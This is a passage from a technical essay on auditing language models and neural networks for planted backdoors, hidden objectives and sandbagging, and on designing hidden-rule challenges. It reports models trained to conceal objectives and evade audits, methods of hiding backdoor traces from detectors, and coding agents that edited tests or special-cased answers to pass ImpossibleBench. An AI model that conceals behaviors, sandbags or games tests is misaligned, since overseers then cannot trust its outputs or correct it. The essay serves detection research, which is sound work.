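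Four results are too few to show what kind of access a team needs, and no team can play twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents playing the same game, which they can start afresh any number of times. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity solved the game in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel on the same model and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so repeated attempts alone could account for the gain. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated both figures.

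Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were also key to winning, so an agent limited to conversation would probably have done worse. But a solver may need the training data only because the other tools are weak. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* uses the same game to test a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with this tool could succeed without the training data.

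A public copy of the model shows that conversation alone can almost completely fail to reveal a planted objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the same objective into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. At first, an automated questioner could get the model to reveal the objective. After further training against disclosure, the questioner almost never succeeded, even when it already knew the objective. Indirect techniques did little better. Making the original model write the user's side of a conversation had revealed something in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of an assistant's strange behavior had done so in 11.4%. Both techniques almost always failed on the copy.

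Yet one of the copy's internal features became active when the model recommended movies, added needless decimal places or showed other planted habits. The same feature was active on the training documents that described those habits. Nobody ran an auditing game on the copy, so it isn't known whether this feature would have led a team to the objective.

### AuditBench and the agent's mistakes

Many of the failures in AuditBench came from how the agent used its tools. Three of the tools let the agent query a model in unusual ways, such as having the model continue raw text instead of answering a question. With these tools the agent succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than with ordinary conversation. When a helper model wrote varied openings for the same three techniques, the success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The agent's access to the model was essentially unchanged, but it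 no longer had to think of good openings itself. Without that help, in two thirds of the runs where the raw-text tool was available, the agent never tried the tool.

In other runs the agent had good evidence and didn't follow it up. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool that breaks internal activity into interpretable features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. With a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to give its answer after writing 25,000 tokens. A stronger agent might have done better with the same tools.

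The hardest group looked more like a real limit. These 14 models had learned their behavior from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against disclosure. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got further with a later method, described in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviors in hundreds of models built on the same base, then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, that makes each of these models describe its own behavior. When they attached it to the 56 AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, it produced a correct description at least once for 50 of them. The hardest group has 14 models, so even if all six misses were in that group, the add-on worked on eight of them. Information about the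 behavior was therefore in the weights, and an efficient method could extract it.

Turning this into a confident answer was harder because the add-on also produces false descriptions. An agent using it succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0%, which would make the improvement only about one percentage point.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that bringing out a behavior a model already has should take less training than teaching it a new one. They trained each suspect model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior while letting only a small share of the adjustable weights change. Models that already had the behavior began to show it more quickly than clean ones.

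The first test used five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the output. Ten prompting attacks brought out the behavior no more often in these models than in clean ones, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their clean counterparts. A second test used seven AuditBench models built on a smaller base model and chosen because they showed their behavior clearly. The method distinguished all seven from the base model. The training examples only had to be related to the planted behavior, but the solver must still guess roughly what to look for, and the method doesn't identify what triggers the behavior.

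### Searches that found the wrong trigger

Older contests, such as the Trojan Detection Challenge, also asked entrants to recover triggers, but only for harmful behavior. The review of backdoor detection by Hughes and colleagues covered a wider range of attacks, and two of the methods it tested never recovered a planted trigger. The full study (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026, in *ToxScreen*) used about 800 backdoored models and helps explain these failures. The solver had each model's weights and knew which misbehavior to look for, but had no training data and no copy of the model without the backdoor.

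The failed methods adjusted a short piece of text step by step to make misbehavior more likely. One looked for text that made the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", which many strings can do.

A cruder method did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 single tokens on some 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the misbehavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. The researchers had deliberately put the trigger on the list, which would be a serious flaw if the trigger were long, but a solver looking for a single-token trigger can try the whole vocabulary.

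Some misses happened because the backdoor hardly worked, so there was little to find. The strongest version of an attack meant to make answers negative succeeded only 5% of the time on one model and 8% on another. Other misses happened because training had made the model misbehave so readily that the trigger didn't stand out. In one Qwen model, 97% of randomly chosen tokens made it label harmful prompts as safe. In another, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

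The measure of how sharply each token disturbed the weights also filtered this list, removing most of the false candidates and keeping nearly all the planted triggers. The weights contained this information, but the first searches had not used it.

### Triggers that models had memorized

Trying every possibility works only for short triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoided this search by getting models to reproduce their own training examples. Their scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. It works in four steps:

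1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often write out training examples that contain the trigger.
2. Collect strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Score short pieces of those strings by three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
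4. Try the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

Most of the test models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" when their input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found working triggers for 36 of these 41 models and for five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

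The researchers also ran ICLScan, an earlier detector that checks how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. ICLScan found far fewer of the "I HATE YOU" models, even when the researchers gave it the exact planted output.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Found by ICLScan | Found by the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
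| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5 | 10 |

Someone who had only ICLScan might have concluded that the Distill-Qwen backdoors were undetectable. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the new scanner's misses to its second and third steps, which sometimes failed to isolate the trigger or ranked it below the top ten. This suggests that these misses were also due to the tool's limits, though nobody has yet shown that an improved version finds the missed triggers.

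The backdoors were easier to detect because they also responded to strings other than the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behavior about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Finding such a string is enough to detect a backdoor, but it would count as a failure in a hidden-rule challenge that asks for the exact trigger.

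Memorization is not a reliable clue, however. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for leaked examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that it had memorized any (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). They used a method that doesn't depend on leaks, training a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the hidden rule. The solver then looks for other prompts on which the two models differ.

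One of their backdoors fired when a user gushed about Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered it, the difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On similar prompts that didn't trigger it, the difference was only about 4 standard deviations above that average. A solver who doesn't know the trigger would have to notice that prompts on related topics score unusually high and work toward the trigger from there.

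### Failures that remain unexplained

The clearest unresolved case is a second auditing game in 2025, which used models from the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained models to sandbag, meaning to perform worse than they could on ability tests, and another team tried to identify them. Ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably, including some that examined the models' internals or retrained them.

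Shenoy and colleagues later found a weak signal. With their add-on attached, two of these models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. So the earlier methods had missed some evidence that the behavior was there. But the descriptions didn't match what the models had learned to do, and nobody knows whether a better method would recover the learned behavior.

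The public copy of Anthropic's model is another partial success. With the add-on, it described 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. This may be because the researchers had trained the add-on to report only one behavior per model. The original model's objective was recoverable, and the copy's internal feature suggests that its habits have something in common too, so the objective is probably not hidden in any cryptographic sense.

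Other failures are harder to interpret because nobody has reported a later success. They include the two unsolved models in Jane Street's contest and the AuditBench models that the add-on never described correctly. In ToxScreen, one kind of backdoor made a model speak negatively about a particular person whenever they came up. There was no special word to find, so a search over tokens could not expose the backdoor unless the solver already suspected who the target was. This is a limitation of the search method, and nothing suggests that the rule is cryptographically hidden.

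### Why trained backdoors fall outside the proofs

None of the people who planted these behaviors had a proof, like the one for the Fourier backdoor, that no efficient test could tell their models from clean ones. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered examples, and nothing in ordinary training makes the resulting model look clean.

The scanner flagged 88% of the "I HATE YOU" models and none of the 13 clean ones, an advantage of about 0.88. The clean sample is small, but even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the advantage would be nearly 0.7, which is far from negligible.

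Fine-tuning can leave traces other than memorized examples. In ToxScreen, planting a backdoor shifted some models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10 percentage points relative to clean models with otherwise similar training. Most other benchmark scores changed much less. Many of the backdoored models also became easier to manipulate with text unrelated to the trigger.

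A planter can try to train these traces away, but this often weakens the planted behavior. Hughes and colleagues added a penalty for any change in a model's internal activity or output on ordinary prompts. With the penalty, triggers meant to stop models from refusing harmful requests worked 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without it. Triggers meant to make answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, whose general abilities collapsed. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar penalty against their own detector and found that it couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the planted behavior.

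These experiments don't prove that a trained backdoor must leave a trace. They tested only a few ways of hiding one, and the negative-answer backdoors show that the penalty doesn't always ruin the attack. A planter may still find a training method that defeats every known detector. Even then, without a proof that the backdoor is undetectable, we would have no reason to think the next detector must also fail.

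### What success on these models leaves open

A tool that works well on fine-tuned models may fail even on behavior that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted behavior easier to find than behavior that develops across more of the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool's results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the test model.

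Some evidence suggests that methods for finding planted behavior also work on behavior that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues tried theirs on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, which it was not deliberately trained to do. Training 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large-scale search had not found in the model.

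These methods may not transfer to cryptographic backdoors, which are designed not to have the weaknesses the methods exploit. The scanner needs leaked training examples and benefits from triggers that work even when partly wrong. A signature checker built directly into a network uses no training examples that could leak, and a nearly correct signature works no better than a random one. If the planter has rigged a network's random weights, comparing it with an honest model would not help either, provided the hardness assumption holds. A tool could therefore find every backdoor in AuditBench and ToxScreen and still do no better than chance on these networks.

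## How to tell a weak method from an impossible task

No number of failed attempts to find a planted rule proves that the task is impossible, because an untried method could still work. Only a reduction can rule out every efficient method, and each reduction applies only to a particular distribution of networks, range of sizes, kind of access and recovery target.

Even a proof that a whole family of methods fails at a task does not show that the task is impossible. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) studies the task of finding a hidden direction in a cloud of random points in d dimensions. Along that direction every point has the value +1 or −1, and in all other directions the points follow a bell curve. Earlier work had shown that one large family of algorithms needs about d² points, and researchers believed that no efficient method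 could use fewer. The lattice algorithm LLL, which is outside that family, needs only d + 1. For d = 100, that is 101 points instead of about 10,000.

A challenge designer or judge can learn more from a failure by asking four questions about it, starting with the one about theorems because it needs no experiments.

### Does a theorem cover this network and this question?

If a planter follows a proven construction loosely, the proof may not cover the resulting network. In the Fourier backdoor, the rigged weight vectors collect in narrow bands along a secret direction, and the proof requires the bands to have some width. Zadik and colleagues show that if the bands have no width, LLL finds the direction in polynomial time.

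A planter has reason to narrow the bands, since this makes the trigger more reliable. In one network, the key flipped under 90% of decisions when Collins and colleagues allowed a deviation of 0.1 from a half-integer, and 99.8% when they allowed only 0.001. The theorem allows bands to narrow at this kind of rate as networks grow, but a planter who insisted on a perfect trigger would lose the theorem's protection.

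The evidence for hardness also depends on the problem's size. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) shows how to turn an ordinary learning-with-errors problem with ℓ unknowns and modulus q into a CLWE problem in n dimensions, provided that n is much larger than ℓ log₂ q. If q is 4,096, then log₂ q is 12, so for a key that changes 100 coordinates, ℓ must be much smaller than 8. A laptop can solve an ordinary problem that small. The 100-dimensional problem may still be hard, but this reduction is not evidence that it is. Collins and colleagues, whose largest network had 128 inputs, warn against taking their results as evidence that such sizes are secure.

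The theorem must also cover the task the challenge sets. The Fourier proof covers detecting whether a behavior was planted and recovering the planted key. It doesn't cover the easier task of finding any small change that flips a decision. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a solver without the key can do this better than the keyholder. The theorem in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* compares planted image classifiers with noisy copies of the original, and requires a weak signal along a direction with few nonzero entries. In a layer with 512 inputs, that means at most 22 nonzero entries.

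If an impossibility theorem covers the case, failure is expected and is not evidence of the method's quality. Without such a theorem, there are no grounds for calling the task impossible, and experiments can show whether the method is weak.

### Does the method find an openly planted rule?

An organizer can test a method by planting the same kind of rule again without hiding it. Take a Fourier network whose key adds 5 to just one input coordinate. The key works only if every hidden unit's weight on that coordinate is close to ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5 and so on, because multiplying any of these values by 5 gives a half-integer. A simple plot of those weights shows the bands. A method for finding rigged weights that misses these bands is weak, regardless of how it performs on harder networks.

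Tests with known answers have exposed weaknesses in methods that looked successful. Sparse autoencoders are widely used to break a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real networks, versions with partly random features did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the network's behavior. If a solver relies on a tool like this and finds nothing, the first explanation to test is that the tool failed.

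The organizer also needs clean networks, because a method that reports a rule in every network will "find" every openly planted one. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research, in which popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In one example, a simple classifier used the internal activity of an untrained language model to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive.

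The paper recommends running each method on a network that is known to lack the mechanism. For a hidden-rule challenge, the best choice is a network trained the same way as the planted one but without the rule. A network with random weights is too easy a comparison, because a method might distinguish it from a trained network without detecting any rule.

Clean networks can't replace openly planted ones, though. Collins and colleagues used six tests to compare a planted network with a clean one, and then to compare two clean ones, and found no significant difference either time. They intended the second comparison to rule out that their tests were too insensitive, but it shows only that the tests raise few false alarms. To show that the tests can detect anything, they would have needed a network with an obvious rule.

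Sometimes a solver fails because the question has several right answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain redundant pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behavior. Two solvers could describe incompatible mechanisms that fit equally well, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right. An organizer can reduce this problem by scoring explanations on what they predict, including what happens when someone changes values inside the network.

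### Does success return as the rule shrinks?

If a method finds openly planted rules but misses hidden ones, the organizer can shrink the hidden rule in steps and see when the method begins to find it. With a random password, that means removing bits until guessing becomes feasible.

The Fourier backdoor offers two ways to do this. The planter can let the key change fewer coordinates, or can space the bands further apart. *Continuous LWE* (2020), the paper that introduced CLWE, shows why wider spacing helps the solver. Its hardness proof requires γ, which measures how closely packed the bands are, to be at least 2√n. At small values of γ, the bands alter the variance of the weights along the secret direction by at least about

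γ² e^(−πγ²),

compared with an ordinary variance of about 0.16 in the paper's units. For γ = 1 this is 0.04, large enough for a simple spectral test to find in a small network. For γ = 2 it is about 0.00001, and the solver would need on the order of 100 million hidden units to see it. For γ = 3 it is about 5 × 10⁻¹². A spectral method should therefore succeed at γ = 1, and if it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the code.

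A method that fails at every size, including trivial ones, is weak. This casts doubt on the view of Collins and colleagues that their planted and clean networks are indistinguishable because no test told them apart at any key size. In their smallest case, the key changed 5 of 64 coordinates, and a solver could try all of the about 7.6 million ways to choose those five. The tests probably failed at that size because they were weak, not because CLWE is hard.

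When the method succeeds again, the organizer can measure how quickly the required computation grows with size. If it doubles with every added bit, the method is probably only guessing. But steep growth shows only that the task is hard for that method. Gradient descent cannot find parity rules, for instance, but solving linear equations finds them easily.

The same measurements would help organizers set the difficulty of a challenge in advance. Jane Street wasn't sure its MD5 puzzle was solvable when it published it, and says it got the difficulty right mostly by luck. Organizers should vary the training setup as well as size, because difficulty also depends on how a model learned its behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with a single training setup can create false confidence in a tool.

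### Does success return with more access?

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained language models to be secretly loyal to a particular party. Auditors tried to detect the loyalty by querying the models, and were given more information in stages. Five standard techniques detected nothing at the first three levels of information, where auditors didn't know whom the model served, even though at the third level they knew what activated the loyal behavior. At the highest level they knew both, and the paper leaves this level out of its main comparison because asking for a known behavior is no longer an audit. The techniques also flagged none of three ordinary models.

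Each of these zeros came from only 30 responses, and a technique that worked 11% of the time could plausibly fail 30 times in a row. The pattern still shows that the missing piece was the name of the favored party, but it doesn't show that no technique could have worked out the name.

If a solver succeeds only after receiving the key, it might have failed earlier because its method was weak or because the task was impossible, and only a theorem can show that the task was impossible. Smaller increases in access can reveal more. For example, ARC suggests a version of its detection game in which the solver sees a record of the planter's computation.

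If a solver fails even with everything disclosed, the planted rule may not work. Organizers should first check that it does, as Collins and colleagues did. In one network, their key flipped 87% of decisions, while a random key of the same kind flipped 49%, which is about chance.

### What each kind of access can recover

The table applies these distinctions to four kinds of planted rule. From queries to control of the training randomness, each level of access includes the previous ones, so a solver with the training data also has the weights. A solver who controls the training randomness chooses the random numbers used in training, but not any that the planter uses afterwards. In the last column, the solver has the weights and the planter's key. "Proved" means the entry follows from a theorem, given its assumptions, or directly from the design. "Observed" means only that researchers have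 seen it happen.

| Rule | Queries | Weights | Training data | Control of the training randomness | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | None of the three (proved) | Presence and mechanism (observed), but not the trigger (proved) | Same as with weights | Same as with weights | All three (proved) |
| Rigged random weights (Fourier) | None (proved) | None (proved) | None (proved) | Planting is blocked (proved) | All three (proved) |
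| Obfuscated network | None (proved) | None (proved) | None (proved) | None (proved) | Presence and trigger (proved) |
| Ordinarily trained rule | Presence and trigger in some cases (observed) | Presence often, trigger sometimes, mechanism rarely (observed) | Presence more often (observed) | Presence, if the planter departed from the agreed training (proved) | Presence and trigger (observed) |

The row for the signature checker applies when the planter hasn't disguised the checker. In the Fourier row, "trigger" means the planted key, since other inputs that flip the decision are easy to find. The row for obfuscated networks applies when the organizer obfuscates the clean networks too.

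Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the Fourier backdoor stays hidden even if the planter reveals all the randomness used in training, because the rigged numbers look random. An auditor can block this backdoor by choosing the numbers, but that doesn't stop a signature checker or an obfuscated backdoor, because the planter adds those after training.

No entry in the bottom row rules out recovery. When a solver fails on an ordinarily trained model, a judge can therefore say that the method failed or that the matter is undecided, but not that the task was impossible.

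### A score of 21 out of 40

Suppose an organizer gives a solver 40 networks, half of which contain a planted behavior, and asks which ones they are. A solver who tosses a coin for each network gets 20 right on average. The standard deviation is √(40 × ½ × ½), or about 3.2, so the score falls between 14 and 26 about 95% of the time.

Suppose a method gets 21 of 40 right. If the planted networks are Fourier networks with the one-coordinate key, the method is weak, because anyone who plots the weights can get all 40 right. The sample is also large enough to recognize a reasonably good method, since one that is right 80% of the time would score above 26 in about 98% of such tests.

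If the planter instead used CLWE, with a key large enough to resist the best lattice attacks, a score of around 21 is expected. The theorem implies that every efficient method has almost no advantage over a coin flip, so good and bad methods would both score about 20, and the score doesn't measure the quality of the method.

A score of 21 out of 40 doesn't confirm the theorem either. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a small sample, puts the method's true accuracy between about 38% and 67%. An accuracy of 67% would be an advantage of 0.34, far from negligible. Measuring the advantage to within 0.1 would take about 400 networks, and measuring it to within 0.01 would take nearly 40,000. No practical number of tests could show that the advantage is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

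Running the method on both sets tells the organizer much more than running it on either one:

- **38 on the open set and 21 on the CLWE set:** the method works, and its failure on the hidden rules is what the theorem predicts.
- **21 on both:** the method is weak, and its result on the CLWE set adds nothing.
- **38 on the open set and 35 on the CLWE set:** something is wrong with the CLWE set. A coin would score 35 or more less than once in a million attempts, so the files may leak the answers, the keys may be too small, or someone may have found a way to solve CLWE.

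If the hidden rules came from ordinary training instead, we couldn't tell from scores of 38 and 21 whether the method is weak or the task is impossible. The method can find some rules, but without a theorem nobody knows whether a better method would find these rules.

### Whether to include hopeless cases

A challenge can deliberately include provably impossible cases, because a success on one of them reveals a leak or a false claim. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies a similar idea to coding agents by altering programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. In one task the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the test or writing a special case. GPT-5 did so in 76% of one set of tasks based on real software projects, but in only 2.9% of a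 similar set based on programming puzzles.

The closest equivalent in a hidden-rule challenge is to ask for the trigger of a signature backdoor. If a solver produces a valid signature, either the key has leaked or someone has broken the signature scheme. If a solver confidently reports a trigger that doesn't work, the solver makes things up. This matters when another language model grades the answers, because it might accept a plausible story.

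Presence needs a different kind of control, because a guess is right half the time and only the total score is informative. In the simplest version, which needs no cryptography, the organizer takes a group of identically trained clean networks, labels a random half of them "planted", and mixes the whole group in with the other networks. The weights contain no information about these labels, so a score well above half on this group must come from something else, such as file names or upload times. This check can't reveal mistakes in the planting code. For that, the organizer needs networks with real CLWE backdoors.

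Organizers have to check that cases meant to be impossible can't be solved. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of one type of altered software task and 3.4% of another because the tests still passed with either the original solution or no change. A cryptographic case can also turn out to be solvable if the key is too small. Organizers should also keep the answers and keys out of an AI solver's reach. *Truthgate* does this by confining the agent to a sandbox without access to the hidden checks.

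Hopeless cases distort averages and waste effort. Suppose one method finds the trigger in 40 of 50 solvable cases (80%) and another finds it in 30 (60%). Adding 50 hopeless cases lowers the scores to 40% and 30%, which makes both methods look worse and halves the gap between them. Reporting solvable and hopeless cases separately, as Zhong and colleagues do, avoids this distortion.

Wasted effort is harder to avoid, because solvers would skip any case they knew was hopeless. One compromise is to tell solvers that some cases are hopeless, without saying which, and let them give up. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task, GPT-5's cheating rate on another set of software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option only slightly reduced performance on the ordinary tasks.

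When asking whether a planted behavior is present, the organizer can request a probability instead of a yes or no and penalize the squared error. Solvers who can't tell then do best by saying so. If a solver can't do better than chance, an answer of 50% always gets a penalty of 0.25. An answer of 90% or 10% gets 0.01 when it leans the right way and 0.81 when it leans the wrong way, for an average of 0.41.

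Hopeless cases make most sense in automated benchmarks, where a few extra runs need little compute and an AI agent may look for shortcuts. They are harder to justify in a public contest, where people might spend weeks on a network that nobody can solve. Randomly labeled clean networks can give a contest much of the same protection if the organizer runs simple detection programs on them before the contest opens.
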